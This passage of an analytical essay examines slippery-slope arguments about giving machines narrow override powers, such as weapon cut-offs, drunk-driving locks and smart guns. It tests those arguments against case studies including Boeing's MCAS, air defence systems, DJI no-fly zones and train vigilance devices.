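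Another reason drivers might accept a drunk-driving lock is that it would also restrain other people. Johnny Ehsani and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2022 that nearly two-thirds of American adults supported the requirement for new cars to have the technology. A sober person can reasonably agree to a lock he would resent when drunk, especially if it also stops other drunk drivers. But the people surveyed were judging an idea, and none of them had yet been sober and unable to start the car because of the lock.

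## What must the slippery-slope argument show?

Representative Scott Perry opposed the drunk-driving lock by warning that a car able to shut itself down could easily let the government do it remotely. This is a slippery-slope argument, which opposes an acceptable first step because it makes an unacceptable one more likely. Opponents of a missile that spares hospitals could argue in the same way that it leads toward machines that choose whom to kill.

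*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) divides slippery-slope arguments into three parts: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later decision that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 1985 article the paper draws on, called the later decision the danger case. In Perry's argument, the lock was the first step and remote shutdown was the danger case. As for the process, he only hinted that the technology would already be in the car.

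The process has to raise the chance of the danger case, but it doesn't have to make that case certain or even probable. So replying that a cut-off "won't necessarily" lead to anything worse doesn't refute the argument. The argument does fail if the danger case is just as likely without the first step.

### A ladder of powers

If machines' authority to override people's control of weapons grew as feared, each new power would require new engineering and new permission.

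| Power | New ability | New permission |
|---|---|---|
| Block a strike on an unexpected red cross | Recognise a symbol and match it to a place | Abort a strike that a person has ordered |
| Block a strike on someone who seems to be surrendering | Follow a person's behaviour and infer an intention | Act on an interpretation instead of an agreed sign |
| Block a strike that would cause excessive civilian harm | Estimate the harm and the military value of the target | Reject a commander's weighing of lives against advantage |
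| Refuse a whole mission | Understand the purpose and likely course of an operation | Withhold the weapon before any particular strike |
| Choose targets | Identify enemies as well as protected people | Start an attack that nobody specifically ordered |

Armies can take the steps on this ladder out of order. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI already includes red crosses and surrender on its short list, although a surrender beacon would be far easier to detect than a person's intentions. Arkin's ethical governor assessed proportionality for robots that already chose their own targets, which is the top step of the ladder.

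An opponent of the red-cross check must also say which power is the danger case, and why. A missile that could reliably recognise surrender would save people whom the law protects, so reaching that point might be progress. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related objection, that people who take the later step will think it right at the time and that today's critics have no special claim to know better. They reply that an early decision can create bad circumstances in which a later one is the best choice left. For example, an army that had let its planners' skills decay might be right to trust a machine's judgement of proportionality over theirs, but it would have been better off keeping the skills.

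### When no clear line separates the steps

In the logical version of the argument, no principled line separates the first step from the danger case, so anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Philosophers call this puzzle the sorites, from the Greek for "heap". Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but repeating this often enough leaves a single grain. In a 1992 book that Rizzo and Whitman summarise, the philosopher Douglas Walton distinguishes this type of slope from those that work through precedent or cause and effect, and adds a fourth type that combines all three.

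Rizzo and Whitman show how precedent can turn the puzzle into an actual slippery slope. Suppose a decision-maker scores cases from 0 to 1 by how clearly they call for some action, and treats two cases as alike if their scores differ by less than 0.1. A decision to act at 0.95 becomes a precedent for acting at 0.90, which becomes a precedent for acting at 0.85. After 17 such steps, the decision-maker acts at 0.10, where action is plainly wrong, although each comparison looked reasonable.

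A cut-off that stops a weapon from firing on surrendering soldiers could expand in small steps. Designers might begin with a soldier who switches on a surrender beacon, then add one who waves a white flag, one who raises his hands, one who drops his rifle, and finally one who merely stops moving. Each case resembles the one before it, but a soldier who has stopped moving may just be taking aim.

The reasoning is flawed because each case can be similar to the one before it without being similar to the first. If designers compared each new case with the original one at 0.95, they would accept 0.90 and stop. Legislators can also draw a partly arbitrary line, as they do with the blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent. Rizzo and Whitman warn that this can move the dispute from applying the line to choosing it, since a critic can always ask why the limit is not 0.07. But once there is a line, people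 who want to change it must at least argue for the change openly.

They expect slides to be more likely where a rule uses vague concepts, where the facts needed to apply it are hard to obtain, and where decision-makers disagree about its purpose. By those standards, recognising a protective emblem, the bottom of the ladder, is fairly safe because treaties define the emblem. Surrender is vaguer. Proportionality has all three problems. "Excessive" has no agreed measure, nobody can observe the military advantage directly, and lawyers and commanders may disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians. The logical version of the argument is therefore stronger against letting a machine infer surrender than against letting it recognise a red cross.

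### How one step can make the next more likely

The causal version of the argument can hold even when there is a clear distinction between two cases, because other people may not draw the line there. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) counts as a slippery slope any situation in which a decision you like materially raises the probability that others will make one you oppose. This answers the common reply that we can stop later if we can stop now, since different people will be deciding later. For example, the generals who revise a list of protected objects in 2040 will not be the engineers who hard-code it this year.

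Volokh, a law professor, identifies several mechanisms by which slippery slopes can work. The simplest is that a first step can lower the cost of the next, which he illustrates with cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want basic ones, and 60 per cent want cameras that also recognise faces and keep their recordings. But 30 per cent of each group that wants cameras think they are too expensive. A proposal for the full system would win only 42 per cent, while basic cameras would win 56 per cent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60 per cent, so the voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

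Similarly, a missile that already has a camera, a processor and a connection to its steering might need only new software to look for raised hands as well as red crosses. Judging proportionality would require far more, since someone would have to supply the changing military value of every target. Volokh notes that a government could prevent the slide to face recognition by buying cameras that won't work with it. The equivalent for a missile would be a receiver that detects only a hospital's electronic beacon, because no software update could enable it to interpret behaviour.

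A rule can also lead to further rules by changing people's attitudes. People who lack the time to study a question often take the existing law as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, for instance, may reasonably assume that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. What people infer from a rule depends on why they think it exists. They might conclude from cameras that photograph drivers at red lights that the police may record lawbreakers, or that the police may record everybody in public. Similarly, they might conclude from a red-cross check that an army may build its own decision to spare hospitals into a missile, or that machines may stop soldiers from doing wrong. The second conclusion would support every veto on the ladder.

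Volokh suggests, but does not claim to prove, that this effect is strongest when a subject is complicated and few people already have firm views on it. Missile software fits that description well. Some campaigners have hoped for such an effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who supported a total gun ban and wrote that the real use of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" before confiscation.

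Small changes can add up even if nobody's opinion shifts, because people tolerate each one. Volokh's example is a ban on rare .50-calibre rifles, which most people would let pass because they have more important concerns. Journalists also tend to lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. An army could keep lengthening a missile's list, and lower the confidence it needs for an abort, without anyone outside noticing. The draft rules from the UN expert group would make this easier, since they recommend a new legal review only for changes with a significant impact.

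A first step can also shift political power. Volokh imagines a public split equally between gun owners, 80 per cent of whom oppose a handgun ban, and non-owners, 25 per cent of whom do. Opponents of the ban make up 52.5 per cent of the public. If compulsory safety classes gradually reduce owners to 40 per cent of the public, opposition falls to 47 per cent and the ban can pass, although neither group has changed its mind. A law requiring gun locks could similarly shift power by creating companies that depend on selling locks and have money to lobby for wider use. Within an air force, power might shift the other way if pilots tired of false aborts lobbied against any extension.

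Volokh also describes political momentum, which depends on how strong a movement looks. If campaigners win a vote on a modest measure, legislators may conclude that opposing the campaigners is risky and support the next measure. Another slope he describes begins when people evade a rule. Some voters who never wanted the rule will still back strict enforcement, because they dislike seeing a law flouted more than they dislike the rule itself. If soldiers began to carry a second rifle without a lock, their commanders might react by locking every weapon in the unit.

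The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that an intermediate rule may not last if it is burdensome to apply or invites errors. MinAI's rule about unexpected emblems might have this weakness, because planners must record every emblem they have already considered. If the records were poor, an army might expand machine override by telling its missiles to abort at every red cross, or it might reduce machine override by removing the check.

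Two decisions that are harmless on their own can also have a worrying combined result. Rizzo and Whitman show that if 51 per cent of voters support one policy and 51 per cent support another, as few as 2 per cent may support both. One majority might want missiles that recognise protected people, while another wants missiles that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Adopting both policies produces a missile that interprets what people are doing and acts without human approval, which is much of what a weapon needs to choose its own targets.

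### Can a veto turn into a power to fire?

The clearest line on the ladder separates the top power, firing, from the powers below it, which only stop something. Engineers can build that limit into the wiring. A lock in the circuit between the trigger and the firing pin can break the circuit, but it cannot complete it unless someone pulls the trigger. For the machine to fire by itself, someone would have to add a second path around the trigger, which an inspector could find. The logical version of the argument therefore fails here, because accepting a veto does not commit anyone to accepting a power to fire.

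Designers may not respect the line. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticises Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that only restrains attacks, and proposes a "safety switch" that can also begin them. The weapon's sensors produce a "codified key", a data record of the target's location, behaviour and likely status, which activates one of 14 rules. One rule prevents attacks that the laws of war forbid, and another keeps the weapon tracking a person who has surrendered without attacking. A third aborts a missile in flight if the "man planting a roadside bomb" turns out to be a toddler playing with marbles. But another rule has the weapon strike back at an aggressor, and a "Gotcha" rule has it attack a target that its observations show to be hostile.

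Musandu does keep some limits. If a key activates two rules at once, the system cancels both and waits for a new key. People decide whether military action is necessary and whether the operation as a whole is proportionate. He would also let a weapon use unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without people labelling the examples, to restrain attacks but not to start them. This distinction is sensible but hard to reconcile with the "Gotcha" rule. He would presumably answer that people set the weapon's thresholds before the mission. His switch exists only on paper, so it shows how easily a designer can put both powers in one device, but not how often armies would do so.

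The powers also overlap in the information they require. A red-cross detector contributes little to choosing targets, because the absence of a red cross does not make a building a military objective. Software that assessed proportionality would contribute much more, since it would have to identify the target and estimate the value of destroying it. An army with such software would still need to authorize the machine to fire, but it would have solved much of the technical problem of choosing targets.

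A machine with a broad veto can in effect choose the target. If a commander proposes ten targets and the machine refuses nine, it has largely decided which building the missile will hit, even though it has not fired. This could easily happen if the machine may refuse missions on general moral grounds, but if it may refuse only targets that bear an emblem on a short list, it could happen only when nearly every target had one. The distinction between refusing and firing therefore gives less protection as the grounds for refusal widen.

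### How the gun-lock proposal widens

In their proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues move from a lock on a rifle to AI that watches a whole city, and then to a lock on drunk drivers' cars. They end by inviting other researchers to guard whatever else people use to cause horrible harm.

Extending the proposal from the rifle to the city resembles Volokh's slope from evasion to enforcement. Killers could use rifles without the lock, so the proposal widens to close that gap and ends up affecting many people who have never touched a gun. Huffman, in *Quote of the day*, a hostile post on a gun-rights blog, argues that if the city's AI had so many ways to stop an attacker, nobody would need the lock. That doesn't follow, because a lock could still stop attackers whom the sensors missed. But adding the sensors changes what Bringsjord and colleagues are asking the public to accept.

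The conditions that trigger an override widen, as well as its location. Bringsjord and colleagues reject the suggestion that the AI should enforce only the law, partly because they want it to behave ethically where local laws differ wildly from "standard Occidental ethical theories". Somebody would then have to decide which ethical theory takes precedence over a country's laws. Their summary of the program's rules is broader still, and includes a ban on preventing other people from achieving their goals unless the doctrine of double effect allows it. Taken literally, that would forbid winning a race. The wording is probably loose, since elsewhere they refer to ending an innocent person's chance to pursue any goals at all, but it shows that a general principle can apply far beyond the case that inspired it.

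This shows what three researchers would like to build. It has some value as a warning. Volokh argues that voters who can't study every proposal may reasonably distrust a modest one from people who openly favour something broader. A gun owner who would accept the lock but fears the city of sensors therefore has a reason to oppose both. Legislators could still adopt the lock without the paper's other proposals.

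Anyone who argues that limits on firearms will lead to control of the population must show how one would lead to the other. The most plausible mechanism is that the limits would make later control easier. Volokh makes a similar case about gun registration, since police could use the records to decide whose homes to search if a ban followed. A lock that accepted remote updates would make confiscation easier still, because a government could disable every gun in a district without searching any houses. One commenter on Huffman's blog asks whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government would control the updates. This mechanism would largely disappear if the lock had no radio and its rules were fixed in hardware, as Bringsjord and colleagues propose.

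Al-Ali's example of compulsory emergency brakes, in Verfassungsblog, shows that a society can limit what people do with dangerous machines and remain free, but the example doesn't address remote updates. He also cites New Jersey's limit of ten rounds for a civilian magazine, and concludes that legislators may already interfere with how guns function and that the remaining question is whether they should go further. Gun owners could fairly object that he is using one restriction as a precedent for the next, which is what they feared. However, he makes any legal requirement depend on evidence that the technology works.

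### Four steps at 70 per cent

The ladder has four steps from blocking a strike on a red cross to choosing targets. If each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance of going all the way is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

A slide can be unlikely even when every step is likely. People who describe each step vividly tend to overlook this.

Multiplying is a mistake, however, if 70 per cent is the chance of each step considered separately and the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance of a major war in which jamming cuts the links between weapons and their operators. In that war each step has a 90 per cent chance, and without it each has a 50 per cent chance. The average is still 70 per cent, but the chance of all four is now:

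(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.5⁴) = 0.36

The total rises because one step happening is evidence that the war has come, which makes the other steps more likely. If a single cause decided all four steps, the chance of all four happening would be 70 per cent.

A shared cause helps the slippery-slope argument less than it seems to, though. In this example the war pushes armies up the ladder, and it might do so whether or not they had ever fitted a red-cross check. The argument needs the difference that the check makes. Let *p*₁ be the chance of the danger case with the first step and *p*₀ the chance without it, let *D* be the harm of the danger case, and let *B* be the net benefit of the first step. Refusing the first step is better when:

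(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* > *B*

Suppose that red-cross checks would save 1,000 lives overall, and that weapons choosing their own targets would take 100,000. An army should then refuse the checks if they raise the chance of such weapons by more than one percentage point. If the chance is 36 per cent with the checks, the army should fit them if it would be 35.5 per cent without them, but refuse them if it would be only 30 per cent.

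A small chance of a grave enough outcome can therefore justify refusing a first step that achieves little. Volokh agrees that a very bad possible consequence may be a reason to oppose a measure even if the odds are fairly low. The case for refusal is stronger if the harm would be hard to reverse. But nobody knows these probabilities to within a percentage point, and an opponent who is free to imagine any catastrophe can make *D* large enough to rule out any measure. History is an imperfect check on such guesses because, as Rizzo and Whitman point out, people who heed a warning can prevent the slide it predicts.

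Making the feared outcome less likely is often better than giving up the first step. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns could make modest gun controls easier to pass, because owners would no longer fear that a ban would follow. A treaty that banned machines from choosing human targets might similarly reassure opponents of cut-offs, to the extent that they trusted governments to obey it.

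### The opposite slope

Refusing a cut-off can also set a precedent. On Rizzo and Whitman's scale from 0 to 1, the direction of the slide depends on which case comes first. If decision-makers start with a case where doing nothing is clearly right, they can move by equally small steps towards doing nothing even when action is clearly right.

Suppose an army rejects red-cross checks because no machine should overrule a commander. That principle would also exclude a lock that compares the target with a list of hospitals, and the simple check on a gunship's aim that might have prevented the attack at Kunduz. Yet hardly any commander would want to fire at the wrong building.

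American courts have accepted this kind of drawback in protecting free speech. Rizzo and Whitman explain that judges allow few exceptions to that protection, which guards against gradual censorship but also shelters some speech that a government might have good reason to restrict. An army could likewise allow few exceptions to its commanders' authority. That would strongly limit the growth of machine vetoes, but some patients in wrongly targeted hospitals would die as a result.

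Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure can also make a drastic one more likely, because an angry public wants something done. If gun owners blocked a requirement for a simple lock and a gunman then killed children with a rifle that the lock would have disabled, legislators might demand a much more intrusive device.

The worst outcome would combine the two slopes. Whatever armies decide about cut-offs, they may buy weapons that choose targets, for reasons such as speed and resistance to jamming. If they had already rejected machine restraint on principle, they might use those weapons in war with no check for a red cross emblem.

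## Have narrow override powers grown in practice?

In the seven cases below, some machines have gained far more override authority than their designers first gave them, while others have done the same narrow job for decades or have lost authority. For each, the main questions are what triggers the device, what it does, whether the user can reverse it and who controls the rule. How widely a device is installed also matters, because a lock can spread to every new car without gaining any authority.

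### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software on Boeing's 737 MAX. When the aircraft seems close to a stall, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS could always start an action, not just veto one, but Boeing first designed it for conditions that airline pilots hardly ever meet.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how the authority of MCAS grew. MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed, when sensors showed both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds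 and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

The low-speed version of MCAS no longer required a high g-force, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without one, so a high angle-of-attack reading could trigger it. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor stuck at a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, pause and push again. Two pushes that the pilots did not counter would move the stabiliser by 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the old limit. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March after the same kind of failure, killing 157.

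Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, had limited power and pushed the nose down only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version was stronger and also harder to reverse, because the crew had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser and work through a procedure to switch off the electric motor.

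The growth fits the simplest mechanism Volokh describes, in which a first step makes the next one easier. The software was already on the aircraft, and letting it do more was presumably easier than reshaping the wings or tail. The change then got through because review was weak. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". After the redesign, Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the expansion. On the morning two senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

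Boeing disputes the charge of concealment, saying it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff watched the expanded version during flight tests. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, according to its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so some caution about its tone is reasonable. But an international panel of aviation regulators also found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to disconnected groups within the FAA. Boeing could therefore have told someone at the FAA about each change without anyone there understanding the whole system.

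### Alcohol interlocks and speed assistance

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition. American courts began ordering interlocks for convicted drunk drivers in the 1980s. New Mexico extended them to all first offenders in 2005, and most states have since passed similar laws. France has required interlocks in all coaches since 2015, whether or not the driver has an offense. Section 24220, the American law on drunk-driving technology, would put some kind of lock in every new passenger car.

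The coverage of alcohol interlocks has grown much more than their power. A court-ordered interlock usually stops the engine from starting at a blood alcohol level of about 0.02 per cent, whereas the alcohol sensor in Section 24220 would respond only at the usual legal limit of 0.08 per cent. Interlocks also require breath samples during a journey, but a failed sample is typically recorded and sets off the horn or lights without stopping the engine. Record-keeping has expanded, though. Many interlocks now photograph the user, and some report results to the authorities almost immediately.

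It is hard to say how far the early interlocks caused the later laws. The Abbas family's deaths prompted Section 24220, and interlocks contributed little to the passive sensors it calls for. Interlocks may have made people more used to the idea of a car that stops a drunk person from driving, but that would be difficult to measure. In Europe it is easier to see how an early rule could lower the cost of a later one. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to include a standard interface for fitting an interlock. The interface doesn't stop anyone from driving, but if a government later wanted interlocks in more cars, part of the installation work would already be done.

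The same EU law made intelligent speed assistance compulsory in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. This system uses a camera, a digital map or both to find the speed limit, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, had begun to reward speed assistance in 2009. Carmakers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or software that gradually reduces power.

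Speed assistance went from an option to a requirement in 15 years, but its power over the driver barely changed. A driver can still override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the next start. But the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for the requirement, recommended an off switch partly to help the public accept the system while it was new, which suggests that some supporters might be happy to see the switch removed. The switch was still there in 2026, and removing it would take a new decision that voters could see and resist.

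A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets judges order speed limiters for some reckless drivers. Ignition interlocks were at roughly this stage in the 1980s, so researchers can follow the Virginia case from the start to see whether the power grows.

### Air defence

Air defence systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 of them, which at least 60 states have operated, and concluded that a long series of upgrades has moved human operators from active control to passive supervision. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The supervising operator has that long to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the attack.

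In automatic mode, the machine starts the attack and a person can only veto it, whereas in a MinAI missile a person orders the strike and the machine may refuse. The designers of an Indian missile defence system, for example, describe it as so automated that people may be needed only to abort an interception.

The American Patriot system shows how a person's veto can become less effective. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army became so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it reduced the training and experience of its crews. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained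 to react quickly and trust the system.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after these deaths, thinks American law did little to prevent this. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley argues that the Army could in practice comply with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

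Bode and Watts acknowledge that their evidence from the 28 systems has limits. They relied partly on manufacturers' marketing, which may exaggerate what a system can do, and they could not see the secret rules that determine when crews use automatic mode. People can also cause harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system displayed correct data about the airliner's flight, but the operators disregarded it.

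Faster threats probably explain most of the growth. Navies wanted automatic guns in the 1970s because existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles, and ballistic missiles leave even less time. That reason would have applied even if earlier systems had been entirely manual. The crews' loss of skill is better evidence for a slippery slope, because confidence in the early automation led the Army to cut training, which later left crews less able to overrule the Patriot.

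### The smart gun that shops would not sell

In New Jersey, fear of a later ban on ordinary handguns stopped "smart guns" from going on sale. A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, so a child or a thief cannot use it. In 2002 the state passed a law to encourage such guns. The official statement on a later bill, New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019), explains that the 2002 law would have banned the sale of ordinary handguns three years after smart guns became available in shops. Opponents could therefore read in the law itself how a first step would lead to a mandate, whereas opponents of cut-offs elsewhere have to guess.

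In 2014, shops in Maryland and California planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fires only when it is close to a special watch. The Christian Science Monitor's *Death threats stop gun store from selling 'smart' gun. Why?* reports that the National Rifle Association and many gun owners saw it as a "Trojan horse" for compulsory smart technology. Many angry people called both shops, and both quickly backed down, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Andy Raymond, a co-owner of the Maryland shop who received several death threats, had hoped the pistol would appeal to people who were afraid to keep a gun near their children.

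The callers were right that a first sale could lead to a mandate, but selling this pistol would not have started the three-year clock. Later that year New Jersey's acting attorney general concluded that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition of a smart gun, because anybody could fire it while the watch was close enough.

*Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a page by the gun-control group Giffords, notes that New Jersey's 2002 smart-gun law was in effect until 2019 but that the state never implemented it. Governor Phil Murphy said the law had put enormous pressure on manufacturers not to do the necessary research, CBS News reported. This is plausible, but the law cannot be the only cause, because gun owners had already boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after the company promised the Clinton administration, among other things, that it would work on smart guns.

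In 2019 the state repealed the trigger. Under the replacement, New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), a seven-member commission sets standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns. Once the first gun is on the list, every dealer has 60 days to start offering at least one. A dealer who refuses faces a fine of up to $500 for the first offence, up to $1,000 for the second, and a six-month licence suspension for the third. The new mandate is much weaker than the old one, because dealers can still sell ordinary handguns, though Scott Bach, who headed the state's association of rifle and pistol clubs, called the change "swapping one failed mandate for another". Biofire, an American company, began taking orders for a smart gun in 2023. The repeal may have helped, though sensors had also improved a great deal by then.

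Gun owners feared that a mandate would put the lock on more guns, not that the lock would become more powerful. It would have done exactly the same thing whether required by law or bought voluntarily.

### Drones and trains

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, expanded an automatic flight cut-off and then abandoned it. Its drones used satellite navigation to detect zones around airports and other sensitive places, and would not take off or fly there. DJI could add zones through software updates. It added one over central Washington after a drone crashed in the White House grounds in 2015, and in 2017 it blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using drones as weapons.

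In January 2025 DJI removed the enforced zones in the United States. Its app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. The company said that responsibility should rest with the operator and that American regulators did not require it to block flights. The old system was also a burden because police, firefighters and surveyors with permission to fly had to ask DJI to unlock their drones. The zones were an intermediate rule that did not last because it was troublesome to run. Critics of the change worried about collisions with aircraft; days earlier, a small drone had damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

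DJI still has as much control over the rule as before. It removed the zones with the same kind of update it had used to add them, and could presumably restore them the same way.

The train driver's vigilance device has changed far less. Its ancestor, the dead man's handle, dates from the early electric railways and stops the train if the driver lets go. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, but the weight of his legs seems to have held down the pedal that served as the dead man's handle. The train sped up and left the track on a curve, killing him and six passengers. To guard against this, a vigilance device sounds an alert when the driver has been inactive for a while and applies the brakes if nobody responds. The trigger widened from a driver letting go to a driver not reacting, but the purpose and the action stayed the same.

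Railways have given machines more authority over drivers, but mostly by adding separate systems rather than by expanding the powers of the vigilance device. In 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran through a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required many American railways to install positive train control, which can stop a train that is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. A study of the vigilance device alone would miss most of this growth in machine authority.

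### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Action | Finality | Control of the rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, before the crashes | Wider: lower speeds | Stronger: 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Harder to reverse than on the tanker | Same: Boeing, under the FAA | Same |
| Alcohol interlocks | Higher alcohol limit for ordinary drivers | Mostly the same, with more reporting | Undecided for ordinary drivers | From courts towards legislators | Much wider |
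| EU speed assistance | Same | Same | Same: the driver can override | From carmakers to the EU | Much wider |
| Air defences | Wider: more kinds of target | Stronger: can fire automatically | Less time to intervene | Same: armed forces | Wider: more countries |
| New Jersey smart guns | Same | Same | Same | State dropped the automatic mandate | Little or no growth |
| DJI no-fly zones | Wider, then narrower | Weaker: a warning instead of a block | Easier to override | Same: DJI | Narrower |
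| Train vigilance device | Slightly wider | Same | Same | Same: railways and regulators | Wider as railways adopted it |

The machine's own power grew substantially in only two of the seven cases, MCAS and air defences, and both systems could start actions from an early stage. No device in the seven cases began with only the power to stop something and later gained the power to start something, which is the step that opponents of vetoes on weapons fear most. Seven cases are too few to rule this out, and most armies would not announce such a change.

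These cases are also a biased sample. MCAS is well documented because two aircraft crashed and Congress investigated. There are no congressional reports on the switch that stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door, or on the blade-stopping lever required on new American walk-behind lawnmowers since 1982. Suppose 10 out of 100 cut-offs have grown. If writers discuss half of those and one in 20 of the others, they will discuss about five that grew and four or five that didn't, so about half the cases discussed will show growth even though the true rate is 10 per cent.

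A researcher could get a better estimate by listing every automatic cut-off that regulators required in a given year, such as 1990, and checking how each has changed since. The list would miss devices that failed before anyone required them, but it would include those that attract little attention. It would still not show what caused any growth in override powers. In air defence, faster missiles could explain most of the growth, whereas in New Jersey the law itself would have made a first sale trigger a mandate.

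### A fresh review after every change

MCAS is the strongest evidence for reviewing a cut-off again whenever its function changes, but it is also evidence that such a review can fail if the company controls what the reviewers learn. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA wrote 88 special papers on features of the aircraft, but none specifically about MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules, which suggests that the rules were too weak.

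The FAA made Boeing undo much of the growth in MCAS's authority before passengers could fly on the 737 MAX again. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that MCAS would have to receive data from two sensors. The revised software also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and leaves pilots enough control to counter it by pulling back.

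Congress changed the wider certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how it could fail. They must also report later changes that would materially alter this information. At set points during certification, the FAA must check whether a system has changed so much that it should count as new. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

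These rules address what went wrong with MCAS, and would probably have made the 2016 redesign much harder to miss. But the word "materially" lets a manufacturer decide that a change is minor. In June 2016, after a test pilot complained that MCAS was working against his controls, Boeing staff discussed what a faulty sensor could do and concluded that the software did not need to be redesigned.

A threshold for review can also let through a series of small changes. If regulators ignored any increase of up to 10 per cent, a company could have raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in 15 steps without a single review:

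0.6 × 1.1¹⁵ = 2.5

Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one they approved in full, instead of with the one before it. The limit would then reach 0.66 degrees and go no further without a review. The same approach would suit legal reviews of weapons under Article 36. Under New Jersey's 2019 law, if the design of an approved smart gun changes at all, the new model needs a fresh decision before it can go on the list. This strict rule might discourage manufacturers from fixing small faults, but it prevents gradual growth.

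### Purpose limits and expiry dates

Legislators can limit what a device may be used for, or set a date when its authority expires. The EU law that requires speed assistance also requires systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers. Under the law, those warning systems may keep only the data they need for that purpose, must delete it immediately after processing and must never make it available to anyone else. An American who worries that a drunk-driving sensor might report drivers to the police could ask Congress for the same wording.

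The wording of a limit has to be precise to be effective. The American requirement for an "affirmative human decision" did not specify how much time or information the person needed, so the Army could satisfy it while the operator's role shrank. A law on missile cut-offs would need to say, for instance, that the software may only abort a strike, and only for items on a published list.

Expiry dates are less reliable. The 2020 aviation law gave manufacturers two years to certify any new airliner that lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. When two later versions of the 737 MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been sensible, since pilots move between versions and benefit from similar cockpits, but it shows that legislators only have to decide again when a date approaches, and can choose to extend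 it.

An expiry date would have been more useful in New Jersey. The trigger in the 2002 law stayed in force for more than 16 years but never made smart guns compulsory. In 2016 Governor Chris Christie vetoed a bill similar to the one Murphy later signed. If the trigger had lapsed after five years, shops could then have sold the Armatix pistol without risking a mandate.

### A veto on its own wiring

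A device connected only to a train's brakes can't make the train go faster, whatever its software does. Engineers could limit a missile's cut-off in the same way by putting it in a separate unit that can send an abort signal but has no connection to the software that selects or tracks targets. Only a change to the hardware could then turn the veto into a power to fire, as with a lock wired between a rifle's trigger and its firing pin.

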